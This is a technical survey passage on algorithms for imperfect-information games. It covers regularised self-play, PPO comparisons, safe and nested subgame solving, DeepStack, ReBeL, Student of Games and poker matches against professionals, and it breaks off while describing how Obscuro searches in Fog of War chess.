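πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ (πₜ(a) × ρ(a)^(αη) × e^(ηq(a)))^(1/(1+αη))

With α = 0 and η = 1, this is the rule that moved away from equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors. With α = 0.2 and a magnet of equal thirds, it moves towards equilibrium. Near equilibrium, the payoff term increases the distance from equal thirds by a factor of about 1.15 per step, but the magnet divides that distance by 1.2.

The magnet can also introduce a bias. In the version of rock-paper-scissors where scissors doubles the stakes, the equilibrium is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors, so a uniform magnet pulls the strategy away from it. One solution is to let the strategy settle, make the result the new magnet and start again. With α = 0.2, this gives:

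| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability (points per round) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting magnet | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.333 |
| 1 | 42.4% | 37.1% | 20.5% | 0.040 |
| 2 | 40.5% | 40.0% | 19.5% | 0.015 |
| 3 | 39.9% | 40.1% | 19.9% | 0.004 |

MMD with a fixed magnet stops at round 1, though it can get closer to equilibrium if α shrinks during training. Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), from 2021, repeats the process with new magnets. It puts the pull into the rewards, as *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) sets out:

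new reward = reward − η ln(πᵢ/ρᵢ) + η ln(π₋ᵢ/ρ₋ᵢ)

In this formula, η is the strength of the pull. Choosing an action more often than the magnet does lowers a player's reward and raises the opponent's by the same amount, so the game stays zero-sum. Holeček and Lisý (2026) note in *NashDreamer* that R-NaD provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, while MMD with a fixed magnet converges only to an equilibrium of the altered game. R-NaD's proof assumes that the program solves each round exactly, which a neural network doesn't do.

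In 2022, DeepMind used R-NaD to train DeepNash, which played Stratego at the level of top human players. Its results were strong early evidence that regularised self-play could work in a very large game without search. Ataraxos, a later Stratego program, used a method based on MMD and added search during play to reach superhuman strength.

A uniform magnet causes problems when most actions are bad, because it keeps pulling the program back to them. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a version of rock-paper-scissors where players have to walk across a grid to their chosen gesture and forfeit if they don't arrive in time. With a uniform magnet whose strength fell linearly, PPO learned almost nothing for about 7 million steps. *EMAgnet* instead used a moving average of the network's past weights as the magnet, and the program converged within 2 million steps. As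 the program learned to avoid forfeiting, the magnet stopped pulling it back toward actions that led to a forfeit.

### Does self-play need game theory?

Researchers developed NFSP, PSRO and neural CFR partly because they believed ordinary policy gradients would fail in these games. Rudolph and colleagues questioned that belief after MMD did well. Like MMD, PPO maximises reward, encourages mixing through its entropy bonus and limits the size of each update, so Rudolph and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had tuned PPO badly.

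To test this, they wrote software that computes exact exploitability for five games with millions of information sets. In the dark and phantom games, players cannot see each other's moves. A player who tries to take an occupied cell must choose another one, except in the "abrupt" versions, where the player loses the turn.

| Game | Information sets | Value to player one |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
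| Dark Hex, 3 × 3 | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3 × 3 | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom noughts and crosses | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt phantom noughts and crosses | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

They compared NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD with three general policy gradient methods: PPO, MMD and phasic policy gradient (PPG), a relative of PPO. They tried 50 configurations of each algorithm, with three runs per game. They then ran the best five configurations for each algorithm and game ten more times each, with new random seeds. The 7,000 runs (5,250 for tuning and 1,750 for evaluation) lasted 10 million steps each, and the experiment took over 345,000 hours of processor time.

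None of the four specialised methods outperformed the general ones. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. PSRO was uncompetitive in most, though it sometimes found an equilibrium in Dark Hex. NFSP and R-NaD matched the general methods in a few cases but usually did worse. The three general methods, PPO, MMD and PPG, were about equal. Direct matches between the programs gave a similar ranking.

Low entropy bonuses probably explain much of PPO's earlier reputation. The best average results came with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas popular libraries use defaults between 0 and 0.01. A researcher who ran PPO with the default settings would have seen cycling similar to that in the first example.

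Rudolph and colleagues do not claim to have settled the question. Four of their five games are similar, they tested only one algorithm from each of the fictitious play, double oracle and CFR families, and all the algorithms were probably still improving at 10 million steps. The general methods also had an advantage because their tuning began from an entropy coefficient that had already worked for MMD in two of these games. The study covers only model-free learning in two-player zero-sum games. Where a full game tree fits in memory, ordinary CFR variants are far more accurate. In phantom noughts and crosses, discounted CFR reached an exploitability of 0.0004 in 512 iterations, while an approximate test of MMD's network after 10 million steps gave about 0.14.

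### Later evidence

*NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) investigated why R-NaD had done poorly. They kept its altered rewards and changing magnets but replaced its unusual update rule with PPO. This made it worse in some small games, including Kuhn and Leduc poker, but much better in larger ones, so the update rule seems to have been its main weakness in larger games. They also used PPO to train best responses for NFSP and PSRO. Both still often converged more slowly than the regularised methods, which suggests that Rudolph and colleagues' results for them were not just due to an older learning algorithm.

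Yu and colleagues' method, NashPG, adds a magnet to PPO and periodically resets the magnet. It usually reached lower exploitability than MMD. In direct matches, it clearly beat MMD at two-player no-limit hold'em, but in Liar's Dice and Battleship the difference was too small to distinguish from noise. Regularisation is an idea from game theory, so these results support simpler game-theoretic methods but don't show that unmodified self-play is enough.

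Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, found another way to improve PPO. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and player one wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't. In equilibrium both of player one's choices are worth 0, but PPO's usual estimate gives her choice an advantage of +1 or −1 depending on what player two picked. Fan and Farina's program removes this noise by learning a value for every action and averaging over player two's probabilities.

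The change reduced exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned versions of PPO, MMD and PPG in three of the large games, and used about 5% more computation. The program also beat PerfectDou, the previous best program for the card game Dou Di Zhu. After 63 hours of training on four GPUs, it won an average of 33 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the strong poker program Slumbot over a million hands. The margin of error was 19 thousandths, so Fan and Farina do not call this a decisive win.

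Some results in *BluffJAX* (Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo, 2026), which introduces a library of ten games, suggest the opposite. PPO beat random play in Kuhn poker but tended to oscillate in both Kuhn and Leduc poker. Adding NFSP's averaging network improved PPO in both games, though it remained well short of equilibrium in Leduc. Deep CFR nearly converged in Kuhn poker but struggled in Leduc. In two-player hold'em, PPO with NFSP usually lost to ReBeL, which solves parts of the game with CFR during play, even though ReBeL had trained on half as many samples.

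The oscillation shows that PPO can fail even in a tiny game, but PPO reached low exploitability in Kuhn poker when Maidment and colleagues tuned its entropy bonus and reduced the bonus during training. ReBeL's win does not settle the dispute either, because ReBeL uses a model of the game that the model-free programs lack.

All these methods need very many games, which is a problem when each game takes a lot of resources to run. Holeček and Lisý therefore train a network to simulate the game and let the players practise mainly in the simulation. The network must be trained on both players' actions. Otherwise, it cannot distinguish the rules of the game from the opponent's habits, and its predictions become wrong when the opponent changes strategy. In five test games, practising in the simulation substantially reduced the amount of real play needed early in training.

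### Plain self-play in Generals.io

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) tests how well a simple method works in a much larger game. In Generals.io, two players move armies across a grid at the same time, usually seeing only the cells next to their own territory. A player wins by capturing the opponent's general. Each turn lasts half a second, and the program's training games averaged about 730 turns.

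The program trained without human games, using PPO with an entropy bonus. It always played against its current version and received a reward only for winning or losing. The method omits MMD's pull towards the previous strategy, since training was stable without it. The network has 15 million parameters, and training took seven days on four GPUs.

The program then played on the public ladder for two months and ranked first in all ten weekly standings. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%, and 69.6% of those against people rated 100 or above. It beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18. It beat the two strongest earlier programs 13–0 and 22–1, and a connection failure caused the one loss.

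Some additions to plain self-play mattered a great deal. A new network almost never captures a distant general by chance, so the first training games placed the generals two to six cells apart and later games moved them further away. Training on only the quarter of positions with the largest advantages, positive or negative, doubled the number of iterations completed in 24 hours. The version that played on the ladder used a moving average of the network's weights. From iteration 4,000 on, this version was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the latest network, equivalent to winning about 59% of games between them. Straka and colleagues suggest that it retains responses to strategies the current network no longer meets. If so, it provides some of the benefit of averaging past strategies without a population of opponents.

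The match results show that the program is stronger than the best human players, but they don't measure its exploitability. An opponent trained specifically to beat it might find weaknesses that people playing at half a second per move did not. Straka and colleagues also didn't train a league with the same computing budget, so a population of opponents might have produced a stronger program.

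## Re-solving part of the game during play

A strategy computed before play, whether stored in a table or a network, has to cover every situation that might arise. A program can improve on it during play by solving the situation it has reached in more detail. Hidden information makes this difficult because the best strategy for one part of a game can depend on the other parts. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a coin-toss game to illustrate this.

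The coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only player one sees it. She can sell it, which ends the game and gives her 0.5 for heads or −0.5 for tails. If she plays on, player two guesses how the coin landed, and player one loses 1 if the guess is right and gains 1 if it is wrong. If q is the probability that player two guesses heads, playing on earns player one an average of

with heads: 1 − 2q
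with tails: 2q − 1

Player two should guess heads 25% of the time. Playing on then earns player one 0.5 with heads and −0.5 with tails, the same as selling, so she averages 0 whatever she does. Player two cannot hold her below 0, because she can average 0 by always selling. If player two always guesses heads instead, player one sells every heads for 0.5 and plays on with every tails for 1, averaging 0.75.

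Player two cannot work out the 25% from the guessing stage alone. If the sale prices were swapped, so that heads sold for −0.5 and tails for 0.5, player two should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing stage would be exactly the same.

### Solving with fixed beliefs

A subgame is the rest of a game from some point on, including every situation the players may still think possible. In the coin toss, the guessing stage is a subgame that includes both heads and tails. Programs usually start with a blueprint, which is a rough strategy for the whole game that often comes from solving an abstraction. They then try to improve the blueprint in the subgames they reach.

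In Brown and Sandholm's example, the blueprint is deliberately poor. Player one plays on 3/4 of the time with heads and 1/2 of the time with tails. Player two guesses heads half the time and tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which gives player one a payoff of 1. Against this strategy, player one's expected payoff from playing on is 0 with heads and 0.5 with tails. Her best response is to sell with heads and play on with tails, for an average of 0.5.

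The simplest way to re-solve the guessing stage is to assume that player one has followed the blueprint so far. Heads and tails then have relative weights of 3/4 and 1/2, so the coin shows heads 60% of the time, and player two does best by always guessing heads. That strategy raises player one's best average from 0.5 to 0.75. Researchers call this method unsafe subgame solving because the new strategy can be more exploitable than the blueprint.

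Correct beliefs would not fix this, for the same reason as in the left-or-right game. In equilibrium, player one plays on equally often with heads and tails, so player two gets the same expected payoff from every guess.

### Giving the opponent a way out

Safe methods keep the new strategy from being more exploitable than the blueprint. They do this by adding a choice for the opponent at the start of the subgame, in a construction called a gadget game. The basic version, called resolving, works as follows:

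1. For each piece of private information the opponent may have, calculate what she could earn in the subgame by best responding to the blueprint. In the coin toss, these stored values are 0 for heads and 0.5 for tails.
2. Start the gadget game with a chance move that deals the opponent's private information. Its probabilities include the contributions of chance and the program, but leave out the opponent's own choices. Here heads and tails each get 1/2.
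3. Let the opponent either take the stored value or enter the subgame.
4. Solve the gadget game, for example with CFR, and use the program's half of the solution.

If player two always guesses heads in this game, player one takes the stored 0 with heads and enters with tails to win 1, averaging 0.5 instead of the 0.25 player one averages against the blueprint. The solution must therefore be at least as good for player two as the blueprint, so entering must earn player one no more than 0 with heads and 0.5 with tails.

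Many strategies meet these conditions, including the blueprint itself, so resolving may bring no improvement. Maxmargin solving chooses the strategy that makes the smallest margin as large as possible. The margin for a piece of private information is its stored value minus what the opponent can now earn by entering the subgame. If player two never forfeits, the margins are 2q − 1 for heads and 1.5 − 2q for tails, so maxmargin sets q to 5/8, where both are 1/4. To find this strategy with CFR, the gadget game subtracts the stored values from the payoffs and lets the opponent choose which private information to enter with.

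Reach solving also accounts for what the opponent gave up to reach the subgame. Player one could have sold heads for 0.5, while playing on was worth 0 against the blueprint, and the difference of 0.5 is a gift to player two. She can let heads earn up to 0.5 in the guessing stage without giving player one a reason to play on with heads, so she can concentrate on tails. Adding the gift to the stored value for heads changes the maxmargin solution to q = 1/2.

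| Method | Stored values (heads, tails) | Player two guesses heads | Player one's best average | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | – | 1/2, and forfeits 1/4 | 0.5 | – |
| Unsafe | none | always | 0.75 | None |
| Resolve | 0, 0.5 | between 1/2 and 3/4 | 0.25 to 0.5 | No more exploitable than the blueprint |
| Maxmargin | 0, 0.5 | 5/8 | 0.375 | Also less exploitable, if every best response enters where the margin is positive |
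| Reach-maxmargin | 0.5, 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.25 | As maxmargin, with margins at least as large |
| Resolve with equilibrium values | 0.5, −0.5 | 1/4 | 0 | Depends on how accurate the values are |

A program that re-solves whichever subgame it reaches is in effect re-solving all of them, so it has to divide a gift among them rather than use the full amount in each. Suppose that after player one plays on, a public coin flip leads to one of two identical guessing stages, and player one's gift with heads is 0.5. If the program re-solves only one stage, it can let heads earn 1 more there, because player one gets there only half the time. If it does this in both stages, playing on with heads becomes worth 1, which is twice the sale price.

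The last row of the table shows why good estimates can matter more than strict safety. When the stored values are the equilibrium values, the only solution is the optimal 25%. Programs don't know the equilibrium values exactly, but can often estimate them more easily than the strategy. In a version of no-limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round, player two wins about 37 thousandths of a big blind per hand under perfect play. Brown and Sandholm's abstraction, which was 0.02% of the size of the game, estimated this value at 35, although a best response could beat its strategy for player one by 112.

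Errors in the stored values can still make a safe method reject a strategy that is probably better. Suppose the stored values are 1 and 10 for two of the opponent's hands. One strategy holds the opponent to 0.99 and 9.99, and another to 1.01 and 0. A safe method has to choose the first because the second gives the opponent 0.01 more than the stored value for one hand, even though that value may be wrong by more than 0.01. Brown and Sandholm therefore treat stored values as random quantities spread around the estimates, which favours the second strategy.

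### How much re-solving improves a poker strategy

Brown and Sandholm tested these methods in the shortened hold'em game. For the blueprint, they sorted the 1,286,792 information sets for each betting sequence into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups. The program then re-solved the second round without grouping. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand for the larger of two versions of the game.

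| Method | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Resolve | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Maxmargin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Reach-maxmargin | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 |
| Resolve with estimated values | 52.6 | 41.9 | 30.1 |
| Estimated values, random spread and gifts | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

Across three games, unsafe solving improved on the blueprint in eight of nine tests, often by more than the safe methods did. In the ninth, it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable. A designer who cannot measure exploitability in the full game has no way to tell whether unsafe solving has made the strategy better or worse.

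Re-solving also handles bets missing from the blueprint. In another test, one player could bet three-quarters of the pot, a size that the other player's model did not include. The pseudo-harmonic mapping, which treats such a bet as one of the two nearest known sizes, had an exploitability of 1,465. Solving a new subgame after each such bet reduced this to 119 with reach-maxmargin and 148 with unsafe solving. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving because the program repeats it as the hand goes on.

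*Game of Thought* (2026) uses maxmargin outside poker, to help language models seek information. In the paper's preliminary tests, maxmargin worked better than unsafe search.

### Public belief states

Re-solving to the end of the game is feasible late in a poker hand. Earlier in the hand the subgame is too large, so the program has to stop at some depth and estimate values there. Those values depend on how the players reached that point.

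As in the altered rock-paper-scissors game, playing on with heads in the coin toss has no single correct value. If player one plays on more often with heads than with tails, player two guesses heads, and playing on with heads is worth −1. If she plays on more often with tails, player two guesses tails, and playing on with heads is worth +1.

The solution is to assign a value to each public belief state, which consists of everything both players have seen and the probabilities of each player's private information given the strategies in use. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) gives an example from Kuhn poker, which uses three cards. Suppose player one's strategy is to bet with every king, a third of her jacks and no queens. If she checks, she has a jack with probability 40% and a queen with probability 60%. Player two then has a jack with probability 30%, a queen with probability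 20% and a king with probability 50%. Someone who knew both strategies but saw neither hand would hold these beliefs.

Brown and colleagues (2020) explain how such beliefs turn a game with hidden information into one without it. In their example, each of two players receives one of 52 cards, but only a referee can see them. On her turn, a player announces how likely she would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card, and the referee chooses her action using the probabilities she announced for the card she has. Because the announcements are public, both players can update the same probabilities of who holds which card after each move. A position consists of the public events and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player, and a move consists of 156 probabilities, three for each card. This game is strategically identical to the original, provided that the players know each other's strategies.

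### DeepStack: learning values for beliefs

*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) used belief-based values to play two-player no-limit hold'em without storing a strategy for the whole game. Researchers first designed re-solving to save memory. A program could discard its strategy for a subgame, keep only the opponent's values, and reconstruct a strategy later. DeepStack reconstructs its strategy this way every time it has to act.

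Between decisions, DeepStack stores only its own range, meaning the probability that it would hold each hand given its play so far, and a value for each hand the opponent might have. It updates them as follows:

- After its own action, it updates its range with Bayes' rule and takes the opponent's values from the solution it has just computed.
- After new public cards, it removes impossible hands from its range and takes the opponent's values for those cards from the last solution.
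- After the opponent's action, it changes nothing.

DeepStack does not need to update the stored values after the opponent acts, because the opponent could already have secured those values by acting differently. The values therefore remain valid alternatives in the gadget game, even if the opponent has just made a bet that DeepStack's last search did not include. DeepStack never needs to estimate the opponent's range to re-solve.

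Each DeepStack search looks ahead to the end of the current betting round and runs CFR. Both players' ranges change on every iteration, so the program has to re-evaluate the positions at the depth limit each time. It does this with a neural network that takes the pot size, public cards and both ranges, and outputs a value for every hand of each player. DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes, which leaves about 10 million decision points and lets it finish a search in under five seconds on one graphics card.

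Moravčík and colleagues trained the network for the third betting round on 10 million random situations, each of which they solved to the end of the hand. They then used this network to help solve a million random situations from the second round and trained another network on the results. If the network's error is below ε and each search runs T iterations, exploitability is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T

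where k₁ and k₂ depend on the game. Limiting the search to a few bet sizes breaks this guarantee, but it was necessary for playing at normal speed.

### ReBeL and Student of Games: learning which beliefs matter

Most random combinations of hands and probabilities never occur in sensible play, so ReBeL (Brown et al., 2020) generates its training situations by self-play. It searches from the current public belief state, adds the resulting values to the training data, moves to a belief state at the depth limit and searches again. In a hold'em game with betting only in the last two rounds, this reached an exploitability equivalent to about 125 iterations of CFR on the full game, while a network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful.

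ReBeL also doesn't use a gadget game. During play it picks one CFR iteration at random and assumes that both players used that iteration's strategies. In the coin toss, it would always guess heads or always guess tails, depending on the iteration. CFR adjusts player one's strategy until the iterations that lead to heads make up about a quarter of the total, so ReBeL guesses heads about 25% of the time. An opponent who doesn't know which iteration ReBeL picked cannot exploit the individual strategies.

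*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2023) keeps the gadget game and continual re-solving, and adds a search tree that grows towards the most relevant future positions, as in Monte Carlo tree search. The program learns from the results of its games and from further searches on situations that came up in earlier searches. The same algorithm played chess and Go strongly, beat the strongest openly available program at two-player no-limit hold'em, and beat the best previous program at Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a hidden player. Unlike ReBeL, it can search for longer during play than it did in training.

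All these programs use the game's rules and carry information from one search to the next. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (2023) lets programs trained by model-free self-play start a search at any point, without information from an earlier search. The strategy network supplies the program's own range, and an extra network supplies the opponent's values. The program still has to list every history that fits the public information. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* addresses games whose rules the program doesn't have. The program learns a simplified model from play and searches in that model.

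### Letting the opponent choose a continuation

A program can also stop its search early without learning values for beliefs. In the depth-limited solving method of Brown and colleagues (2018), the opponent chooses at the depth limit between several complete strategies for the rest of the game. She must make the same choice in all situations she cannot tell apart. In the coin toss, the options could be "always guess heads" and "always guess tails", and player one would have to find a strategy that works against both.

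If the list of opponent strategies includes every deterministic one, the search finds part of an equilibrium. In poker, a few strategies were enough, partly because the opponent chooses separately at each information set, so ten options at each of 100 information sets give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. For the first betting round, Brown and colleagues generated ten strategies by repeatedly computing an approximate best response to the program's latest solution and adding it to the list. For the second, they used the blueprint and three variations of it, one more likely to fold, one to call and one to raise.

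The program Modicum needed 700 processor-core hours of preparation and played on a four-core processor with 16 GB of memory. The table shows its results against two earlier champions, Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot, which both use precomputed strategies. The figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
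|---|---|---|
| Blueprint without search | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one value per position | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several continuations | +6 ± 5 | +11 ± 9 |

Slumbot's strategy took about 250,000 core hours to compute, and DeepStack's training took over a million. Modicum needs less computation because it evaluates each position at the depth limit once per search, whereas a belief-based program does so on every iteration. But Modicum's searches take longer as the number of continuations grows, and it needs a blueprint that is already close to equilibrium, whereas belief-based values can be learned without one. Pluribus later used several continuations to beat elite players at poker with more than two players, where these guarantees don't apply. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (2026) studies safe re-solving in that setting.

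### The matches against professionals

In 2015, Claudico, which relied on abstraction, lost to a team of professional poker players by 0.091 big blinds per hand. Within two years, programs that re-solved part of the game during play had beaten professionals.

DeepStack played 33 professionals from 17 countries between November 7 and December 12, 2016. Over 44,852 hands, it won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or 486 after an adjustment for luck. Professionals consider 50 a sizeable margin. Only 11 players completed the requested 3,000 hands. DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin and led the eleventh by an estimated 70, which was not statistically significant.

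Libratus, built by Brown and Sandholm, played four top specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em in January 2017. It won by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands, a result statistically significant at 99.98%. The specialists shared $200,000 in prize money according to their results. Libratus used a precomputed strategy for the first two betting rounds and nested subgame solving from the third round on.

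DeepStack's larger margin doesn't show that it was the stronger program. Brown and colleagues noted in 2018 that its professional opponents weren't specialists in the two-player game, and DeepStack had not been shown to beat the best earlier programs. ReBeL later beat Dong Kim, one of the four players who had faced Libratus, by 165 over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69.

Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, has since become a common opponent for new programs. ReBeL beat it by 45 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard deviation of 5. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) reports that a commercial program, which computes its strategy during play, beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 over 150,000 hands in 2022. The program in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) plays from a trained network without search. It won by 13.5 ± 36.7 over 900,000 hands,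 which is too uncertain to show which program is stronger. The programs that search won by the largest margins, but the programs also differ in other ways.

### Replacing the gadget with regularisation

The gadget game and ReBeL's random iteration both address the same problem, which is that player two can have several equally good guesses even when her beliefs are correct. She can choose any of them in a game where the players announce their strategies, because player one can no longer change strategy in response, but in the original game player one can exploit a bad choice.

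*Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by changing the payoffs to pull both players towards a reference strategy, as regularised Nash dynamics does in training. If the reference strategy gives every action a nonzero probability, each subgame with the changed payoffs has a single equilibrium, so a program can solve it from the beliefs alone.

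The coin toss has a new equilibrium when the pull has strength α = 0.1 and the reference chooses every action equally often. Player one then plays on with about 50% of heads and 56% of tails, so the coin shows heads about 47% of the time when player two has to guess. At those odds, player two would always guess tails without the pull, but with it her only best response is to guess heads 25.6% of the time, close to the optimal 25%. If player one knew this, they could win only about 0.006 per game.

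In general, the exploitability of the solution is at most

αT |ln ε|

where T is the number of moves in the game and ε is the smallest probability that the reference gives any action. For the coin toss this gives 0.14, well above the actual figure. Reducing α brings the solution as close to equilibrium as desired, though the solver may then need more iterations.

Sokota and colleagues list several practical advantages of regularised search. It needs no stored values, can start again at any move and can run for as long as time allows. A gadget game needs separate estimates of the opponent's stored values, and a small change in those estimates can cause a sudden change in strategy. ReBeL must use the same number of search iterations in play as in training and follow each solution to the end of the part of the game it searched. Sokota and colleagues' experiments covered only the altered rock-paper-scissors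 game and Kuhn poker.

Mohammadpour, Sokota and colleagues then wrote graphics-processor routines, described in *Entropy regularized subgame solving sequential Bayesian games with public actions*, that made this kind of search 10 to 100 times faster than the programs they compared it with. Gravel, from the same group's NeurIPS 2026 paper, applies regularised search to full two-player no-limit hold'em. Against Slumbot, it did significantly better than ReBeL and Student of Games with a tenth of the training samples and 1/32 of the search budget. This is strong evidence that regularisation makes search more efficient, but it doesn't show that Gravel is less exploitable, because Slumbot plays a fixed strategy with large weaknesses.

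### Where listing every hand stops working

Gravel, like DeepStack and ReBeL, searches from public belief states. In hold'em this is manageable because a player can have only 1,326 two-card hands. But the input to ReBeL's networks grows in proportion to the number of private situations that fit the public information. Brown and colleagues call this intractable for Recon Chess, where players see only parts of the board and have little common knowledge. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) notes that successful programs for games with more hidden information than poker had relied on learning alone, largely because subgame solving did not scale to those games.

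## Planning when the possible positions are too many to list

The poker programs in the previous section store a number for each of the 1,326 hands a player might hold. There are 1,326 × 1,225, or about 1.6 million, ways to deal a hand to each of two players. A computer can easily store a list of either length, but in some other games the corresponding lists are too long to fit in memory.

Fog of War chess uses the moves of ordinary chess, but each player sees only her own pieces and the squares they can move to. There is no check or checkmate, and a player wins by capturing the opponent's king. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on her side of the board. When one piece attacks another, both players learn what the two pieces are, and at least one of the pieces leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the opponent's flag.

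| Game | Possibilities for one side's hidden information | Possibilities for both sides together |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player hold'em | 1,326 | 1.6 million |
| Fog of War chess | 2 × 10⁹ in an extreme case | 4 × 10¹⁸ in the same case |
| Stratego, at the start | over 10³³ | over 10⁶⁶ |

The chess figures come from *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, in which Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm present a program called Obscuro. They imagine a game in which the pawns have blocked each other and both players shuffle their other pieces around their first three ranks. Such games are rare because players try to see more of the board. In Zhang and Sandholm's test games, an average of 17,264 positions were consistent with what Obscuro had seen.

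### Why the solver needs positions that both players have ruled out

A subgame includes the situations each player thinks possible, those she thinks her opponent may think possible, and so on. Together these form the common-knowledge set, the smallest set of situations such that everyone knows it contains the true one, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on.

In Kuhn poker, this set contains all six deals. The diagram labels each deal with player one's card and then player two's. Each link joins two deals that one player cannot tell apart, and the number on the link shows which player.

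```
JQ –1– JK –2– QK –1– QJ –2– KJ –1– KQ –2– (back to JQ)
```

Suppose player one holds the jack and player two holds the queen, a deal written JQ. Both players know that the deal isn't QJ, because each can see her own card. But player one thinks player two might hold the king. If player two held the king, she would think player one might hold the queen. If player one held the queen, she would think player two might hold the jack. These three links connect JQ to QJ, so a solver that works with the common-knowledge set has to include QJ.

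In Fog of War chess, the chains can be much longer. Zhang and Sandholm give an example in which nine links connect two positions that can arise after two moves by each side. Black has advanced two pawns in one position and brought out the queen to attack in the other. It is unclear whether any program can efficiently check if two positions are connected this way, so a program may have to list the whole set.

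### When finding even one history is hard

A program that cannot list every possibility might generate a few instead. Solinas and colleagues proved that even this can be intractable, using a game in which player one secretly sets a row of switches. On each later turn, the game announces a random condition that the setting meets, such as "switch 2 is on, or switch 5 is off, or switch 9 is on". To find one history that fits the announcements, a program has to find a setting that meets all the conditions. This is the satisfiability problem, which no algorithm can solve efficiently in every case unless P = NP.

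Solinas and colleagues also showed that listing every history is efficient only if the number of histories that fit the public record grows no faster than a polynomial in the record's length. A game can meet this condition and still have too many histories to list in practice, as skat and hearts do. When the trick-taking game Oh Hell is played with a full deck, more than 10⁶¹ histories can fit what the players have seen.

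Card games have enough structure to avoid the worst case. Solinas and colleagues' sampler works as follows:

1. Build one legal deal, using a standard algorithm for sending flows through a network. Here the flows are cards of each suit going to each hand.
2. Propose a new deal by exchanging cards between hands.
3. Accept or reject it according to how probable the two deals are under the players' strategies, with a correction for the number of exchanges available from each.
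4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

In the long run, the sampler produces each deal in proportion to its reach probability. In a version of Oh Hell with 544,320 possible histories, 8,000 steps gave a good estimate of the position's value. Solinas and colleagues did not test whether the sampler improves play, and they have no proof of how quickly it converges in general.

### Cutting the knowledge graph

Obscuro keeps the positions that fit its own observations, along with any position that the opponent could not tell apart from one of these. It drops all other positions, since a player in its place would know that the opponent had ruled them out. It does this without ever computing the common-knowledge set.

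In Kuhn poker, player one, holding the jack, would keep the deals JQ and JK and their neighbours KQ and QK. She would drop QJ and KJ, in which player two holds the jack.

The cut can lead to a bad strategy because the dropped deals may affect the best play in the deals that remain. Suppose a program makes the cut just after the cards are dealt, solves the remaining four deals exactly and follows the solution for the rest of the hand. The table shows how it plays as player one.

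| Program's card | Deals it keeps | Its strategy with that card |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | JQ, JK, KQ, QK | Bet one time in three, otherwise check and fold |
| Queen | QJ, QK, KJ, JK | Check, then call a bet one time in three |
| King | KQ, KJ, JQ, QJ | Always bet |

These strategies are incompatible. When the program holds the queen, it leaves out KQ, the deal in which player one has a reason to bet a king. The only remaining deal that gives player one a king is KJ, where player one earns more by checking and waiting for a bluff. In the solution, player one therefore catches some of player two's bluffs with kings and needs to call with the queen only a third of the time.

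But the program always bets when it holds the king, so it never has a king when it checks. Player two can then bluff with every jack, and the program loses an average of 1/6 of a chip per hand instead of the equilibrium 1/18. If the program always bets its kings, it should call with the queen two-thirds of the time.

Zhang and Sandholm introduced an earlier version of the cut in *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021) and gave their own example of how it can make a strategy worse. In their experiments on medium-sized games, however, using it at every decision did not increase exploitability. That version also fixed the program's own strategy in the positions that only the opponent considered possible, whereas Obscuro recalculates its strategy there too. Zhang and Sandholm decided against a provably safe variant from 2023 because it keeps the new strategy close to the old one, and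 the old one is a poor guide when it comes from a shallow search.

### How Obscuro chooses a move

On each turn, Obscuro does the following:

1. It lists every position that fits its observations, usually no more than a million.
2. It takes the search tree from its previous turn and applies the cut. If fewer than 256 of the listed positions remain in the tree, it adds others at random until it has 256 or runs out. In the added positions, it assumes that the opponent can see the whole board.
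3. It builds a gadget game using the opponent's values from the previous search. It uses maxmargin if its current strategy holds the opponent to those values, and resolving if not.
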